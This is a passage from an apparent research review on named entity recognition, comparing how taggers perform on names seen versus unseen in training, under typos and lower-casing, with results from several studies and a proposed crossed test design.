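Augenstein and colleagues tested three taggers designed between 2005 and 2011. On the CoNLL-2003 test set, Stanford's tagger found 94% of the seen names and 79% of the unseen ones, with F1 scores of 95.1 and 82.7. On the first collection of tweets, it found 80% of the seen names and 20% of the unseen ones. Averaged over all 19 test sets, the gap in F1 was 36 points.

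SENNA, an early neural tagger, had a much smaller gap on CoNLL-2003, scoring 93.0 on seen names and 89.5 on unseen ones. Its averages over all the test sets are unreliable because, in several of them, its scores on unseen names are identical to Stanford's scores on seen names, which looks like a copying error.

A tagger can recognise an unseen name because it also uses features that many names share. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of "Xoxarle", which has seven letters and an initial capital like "Kenneth" and ends in e like "Simone", two names that might appear in the training data. Most typos leave such features intact. For example, "Ekcus" has the same shape, first letter and last letter as "Ekeus".

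Lower-casing stops a tagger from recognising familiar names and removes the capitals it uses to find unfamiliar ones. Augenstein and colleagues trained Stanford's tagger on the OntoNotes news and tested it on broadcast news from another collection, in which all the names were in lower case. Its F1 was zero, while a tagger trained on sentences from the second collection scored 41.6. We can't tell from the zero which of the two losses caused the failure.

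Taillé and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. They trained an LSTM tagger on CoNLL-2003 with different word vectors, then tested it on CoNLL-2003, on OntoNotes and on the social media posts of WNUT-17. They converted the types of the other two collections to those of CoNLL-2003. The F1 scores were:

| Test text | Source of the vectors | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
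|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | GloVe | 95.1 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| | Flair | 95.4 | 88.1 | 83.5 | 90.6 |
| | BERT | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes | GloVe | 93.7 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | Flair | 94.0 | 76.1 | 62.1 | 79.0 |
| | BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| WNUT-17 | GloVe | 53.9 | 46.3 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| | Flair | 56.2 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 34.9 |
| | BERT | 57.4 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 37.6 |

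Replacing GloVe with BERT raises the overall score by only 1.2 points on CoNLL-2003, but by 8.1 points on OntoNotes, where the score on new names rises by 16 points. Pre-trained language models therefore help most with names that were not in the training data, and a test set full of names seen in training hides much of this benefit.

The mix of names also affects the total directly. Weighting BERT's three scores on CoNLL-2003 by the shares of the three groups gives the reported total of 90.5. With the same three scores and the mix in WNUT-17, where 7% of the names are exact matches, 14% partial matches and 78% new, the total would be about 84. A change of test set can thus lower F1 by about six points even if the model handles every kind of name as well as before. The clean and noisy parts of a test set are comparable only if they have similar shares of seen names.

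On exact matches in WNUT-17, which are names spelled as they are in the training data, BERT's F1 falls from 95.7 to 57.4. Novelty can't explain the drop, which probably comes from the informal text around the names and from different labelling rules. However, exact matches are so rare in WNUT-17 that this score is based on a few dozen names.

### When the context doesn't settle the type

If a name is unseen or unreadable, the model has to rely on the words around it. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) compares ordinary taggers with versions that receive only the context. Context influenced the predictions, but most of the accuracy came from learning the name tokens.

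The study also tested whether annotators could infer an entity's type from context alone in the examples where the context-only system had failed. In most cases, they couldn't. Sentences often don't contain enough information to determine the type, so some errors on unseen names are unavoidable. However, the annotators sometimes failed where the system succeeded, which suggests that it uses clues people don't notice.

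This helps explain Jaud and colleagues' finding that damaging both a name and its context reduces performance far more than the sum of the two separate effects. When the context doesn't determine the entity type, the tagger can use only the name's remaining letters.

### Names from later years

A second way to test a model on unseen names is to use later text. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, to match the original test set, which consists almost entirely of articles from the same three days of 1996. They labelled about the same amount of text by the same rules. To check their labelling, they also relabelled old articles, and agreed with the original labels at an F1 of 95.5. They trained all models on the 1996 training data. These are five of them:

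| Model | 1996 news | 2020 news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | 91.0 | 72.6 | −18.4 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.2 |
| BERT large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −1.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.0 |

The first row is an extreme case, since another LSTM tagger with GloVe vectors lost only 5.9 points. But the order of the rows is clear, and the two strongest models lost no points despite 24 years of new names.

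The text used to pretrain a language model seems to matter a great deal. When Liu and Ritter pretrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of its original text, which was mostly news from 2007 to 2011, its score fell by 1.3 points rather than 5.3. RoBERTa's pretraining text also included material from the years just before 2020, so it probably contained many of the people and companies in the 2020 articles, even though the 1996 training data did not. A name can therefore be "unseen" because it is missing from the labelled sentences or because it is missing from all the text the model was trained on. Liu and Ritter don't report separate scores for seen and unseen names, so their test can't show how much of each model's drop comes from the names and how much from other changes in the news.

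The organisers of WNUT-17 went further and removed the overlap by design. They took 1,000 labelled tweets as training data and discarded any candidate test post that contained a name from those tweets (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, 2017, *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition*). The remaining 1,287 test posts come from Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange. The test tweets date from the days around recent disasters, such as an avalanche in Italy, so that they would mention places that rarely make the news.

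Seven systems took part, with F1 scores from 26.3 to 41.9. Most handled common first names such as "Becky" well. When a surname was also an ordinary word, as in "Andrew Little", some marked only "Andrew", and foreign names such as "Zlatan" and "Sonmarg" often caused errors. Memorization also led some systems to mark "swift" where it wasn't a name, which Derczynski and colleagues put down to the frequency of Taylor Swift in other datasets.

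These low scores reflect more than the novelty of the names. In one of the task's example tweets, "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", even experts find the name "kktny" hard to detect. It is new, abbreviated and lower-case, with almost no context. The posts have no clean copies, so nobody can score the same names with the spelling repaired. The training set is also about a third the size of CoNLL-2003's, at 65,000 tokens against 204,000.

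### A rough estimate of the lost memory

Combining Taillé and colleagues' scores with those of Jaud and colleagues gives a first idea of how much of the harm from typos comes from the tagger no longer recognizing names it saw in training. If errors in the names made a tagger with Flair vectors treat every name as new but did no other harm, its F1 on CoNLL-2003 would fall 7.1 points, from 90.6 to 83.5, its score on new names. When Jaud and colleagues put one wrong character into every word of every name and left the other words alone, their Flair model lost 16.6 points.

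On these figures, less than half of the drop comes from models no longer recognizing names they saw in training. The rest would come from the damage itself, because a new name in clean text, like "Xoxarle", still looks like a name, while a string with a digit in the middle doesn't.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Most of the seen names are places and many of the new ones are persons. Unfamiliar places may be harder to recognise than unfamiliar persons, in which case losing the benefit of having seen a name lowers the score by more than 7 points. But a model that reads characters may still recognise "Raghdad" as "Baghdad", so one wrong letter need not remove all of that benefit. The two Flair taggers also scored two points apart on clean text, so they were not identical.

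### What MultiCoNER 2 measures

Fetahu and colleagues present the large test sets of MultiCoNER 2 as ideal for assessing how well models generalise to unseen names and cope with noise. In the competition report, they describe the overlap between training and test names as small. This is plausible given the sizes of the English sets. The training sentences contain about 25,000 mentions and the test sentences about 378,000, so the test set has at least fifteen times as many mentions as the training data have distinct names.

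But size doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of unseen names, and no breakdown of the baseline's scores splits names into seen and unseen. The clean part tests the baseline mostly on unseen names, and the noisy part tests it mostly on unseen names with errors, so neither shows how it does on names it has seen.

If the overlap is as small as the organisers suggest, most of the baseline's drop must come from something other than lost memory of the training names. In English, the drop is 7.9 points. Suppose a tenth of the test mentions appeared in training, and typos lowered the model's score on them by 20 points. Those mentions would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points. CoNLL-2003 has more overlap, so settling the same question there requires scoring seen and unseen names separately.

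The pretraining of the baseline, XLM-RoBERTa, weakens this argument. The model learned from web pages, and most names with a Wikipedia article also occur elsewhere on the web, so a typo can still keep it from using what it learned about a name in pretraining. The organisers use this kind of knowledge to explain why models label scientists as artists or politicians, who appear more often in the pretraining text.

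Almost no names in the test are unseen for the competition systems that looked names up in Wikipedia or Wikidata, because the test sentences and their labels come from the same sources. Such a system's clean score measures how well it looks names up, and its drop on noisy text measures how well the lookup handles misspellings. The drop of PAI's string-matching system comes almost entirely from failing to recognize stored names once they are misspelled, though these names were stored in a table outside the model.

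Anyone with a system's output could add the missing split between seen and unseen names, but they would have to sort damaged names by their original spelling. "Somy xpria" is in nobody's training data, so sorting by the string in the test sentence would count every damaged name as unseen and misattribute the effect of typos to novelty.

### Two models with the same drop

A single drop in score can hide differences between seen and unseen names, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 100 names of each kind, and two models process it once clean and once with typos. The table gives their recall rather than F1 because every true name is either seen or unseen, while a false detection belongs to neither group.

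| | Seen, clean | Seen, noisy | Unseen, clean | Unseen, noisy | All, clean | All, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 88 | 76 |
| Model B | 96 | 92 | 80 | 60 | 88 | 76 |

Both models fall from 88 to 76, so they score the same on a normal noisy test set. But Model A loses 16 points on seen names and 8 on unseen ones, as expected if it depends on the exact spelling of names it has learned. Model B loses 4 points on seen names and 20 on unseen ones. It still recognises familiar names when they contain a typo, but it does much worse on unfamiliar names with typos.

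On other texts, the better model would depend on how many of the names are unseen, which the overall drop doesn't show. If 90% were unseen, as in some collections of tweets, both models would find 81.6% of the names in clean text, but with typos Model A would find 72.8% and Model B 63.2%. If only 20% were unseen, both would find 92.8% in clean text, but with typos Model A would find 78.4% and Model B 85.6%.

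The two models would probably need different remedies too. A corrector that replaces misspelled names with the nearest entry in a list of known names could help Model A, but it wouldn't help with names that aren't on the list. Model B would need training on corrupted copies of many different names.

### A test that separates the two

Separating the effects takes a crossed design, in which every combination of the two conditions occurs. The names are seen or unseen, and the text is clean, has an error in the name, or has an error in the context. The same sentences appear in every version, so differences between sentences can't distort the result. Suppose the training data contain "Baghdad" but not "Ekeus":

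| | Seen name | Unseen name |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | official Ekeus heads for **Baghdad** | official **Ekeus** heads for Baghdad |
| Error in the name | official Ekeus heads for **Raghdad** | official **Ekcus** heads for Baghdad |
| Error in the context | official Ekeus heads fot **Baghdad** | officisl **Ekeus** heads for Baghdad |

Only the name in bold counts towards the score. In a sentence with two names, each is part of the other's context, so the software has to damage one name at a time. If it damaged both, an error in "Ekeus" would also lower the score on "Baghdad".

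Four comparisons then have a clear meaning:

- The gap between seen and unseen names in clean text is the advantage of having met a name in training. It is 16 points for both models above.
- The drop on unseen names with an error in the name measures how well the model reads damaged text, since it has no training memory to lose. It is 8 points for Model A and 20 for Model B.
- The drop on seen names minus the drop on unseen names estimates the cost of lost memory. It is 16 − 8 = 8 points for Model A. For Model B it is 4 − 20 = −16, and the negative sign means that familiarity protected the names.
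- The drops with an error in the context show how far the model relies on the surrounding words. They should be larger for unseen names, for which the model has less else to go on.

A fourth row, with errors in both the name and its context, would show whether models can use either one to make up for errors in the other, as they did in Jaud and colleagues' test, and whether they can do so only for names seen in training.

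The third comparison has a weakness because seen and unseen names are different names, and in CoNLL-2003 most of the seen ones are places. If typos harm places more than persons for some other reason, the result will look as if the model failed to recall names it had memorized. Comparing names of the same type and length would help, but changing the training data instead of the test would be cleaner. Researchers could divide the seen names into two halves, then train one model without any sentence that contains a name from the first half, and a second without any sentence that contains a name from the other half. Each name is then seen for one model and unseen for the other. This requires a second round of training and leaves both models with a smaller training set.

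The language model may still have seen the names in its pretraining text. Invented names would rule this out, and so would names from events after the model's training ended, which is roughly what Derczynski and colleagues aimed for. A large language model given only an instruction and no labelled examples has no training set to sort names by, so "unseen" can only mean absent from its pretraining text.

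One wrong letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which the model may recognize just as well, so the software should discard any corrupted name that is itself in the training data. Partial matches should be in their own group, because a typo in "Andrew" may make "Andrew Little" harder to recognize than a typo in "Little" would.

The test set needn't be huge, and it needs no new labels. CoNLL-2003 has 5,648 test mentions, about 2,700 of them unseen. At a recall of 80%, the margin of error for a group of that size is about 1.5 points either way, or somewhat more because names recur, so differences of 8 or 16 points would be clear.

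### Evidence from parts of the design

Each study described here covers some of the cells. Augenstein et al. and Taillé et al. compare seen with unseen names, but only in text without added errors. Fetahu et al. and Jaud et al. compare errors in names with errors in the context, but don't separate seen from unseen names. Comparing their results gives some hints.

Errors in the context around a name may do more harm when the model has not seen the name in training. Jaud and colleagues put an error into every word outside the names of CoNLL-2003, where half of the names are seen, and LUKE lost only 3 points. In the English part of MultiCoNER 2, where few names are seen, about two errors in the context of each sentence were enough to lower the score of the XLM-RoBERTa baseline by about 7 points. But MultiCoNER 2 also has no capitals, its 33 types are hard to tell apart without context, and XLM-RoBERTa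 is a weaker model than LUKE, so any of these differences could be the cause.

The second hint comes from García-Pablos and colleagues, who added the same capitalization and letter errors to English news and to WNUT-17. The three models lost 3% to 6% of their F1 on the news and 14% to 20% on WNUT-17, where the drop was also larger in F1 points. If typos hurt models mainly by cutting them off from familiar names, the loss on WNUT-17 should have been smaller, because it has no familiar names to lose.

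That looks more like Model B than Model A, and it goes against the prediction that typos harm familiar names most. But the evidence is weak. García-Pablos and colleagues had trained the models on text with the same kind of noise, which may have taught them the damaged forms of frequent names. The posts were also full of slang and spelling errors even before the added errors, and the models had far fewer labelled names to learn from.
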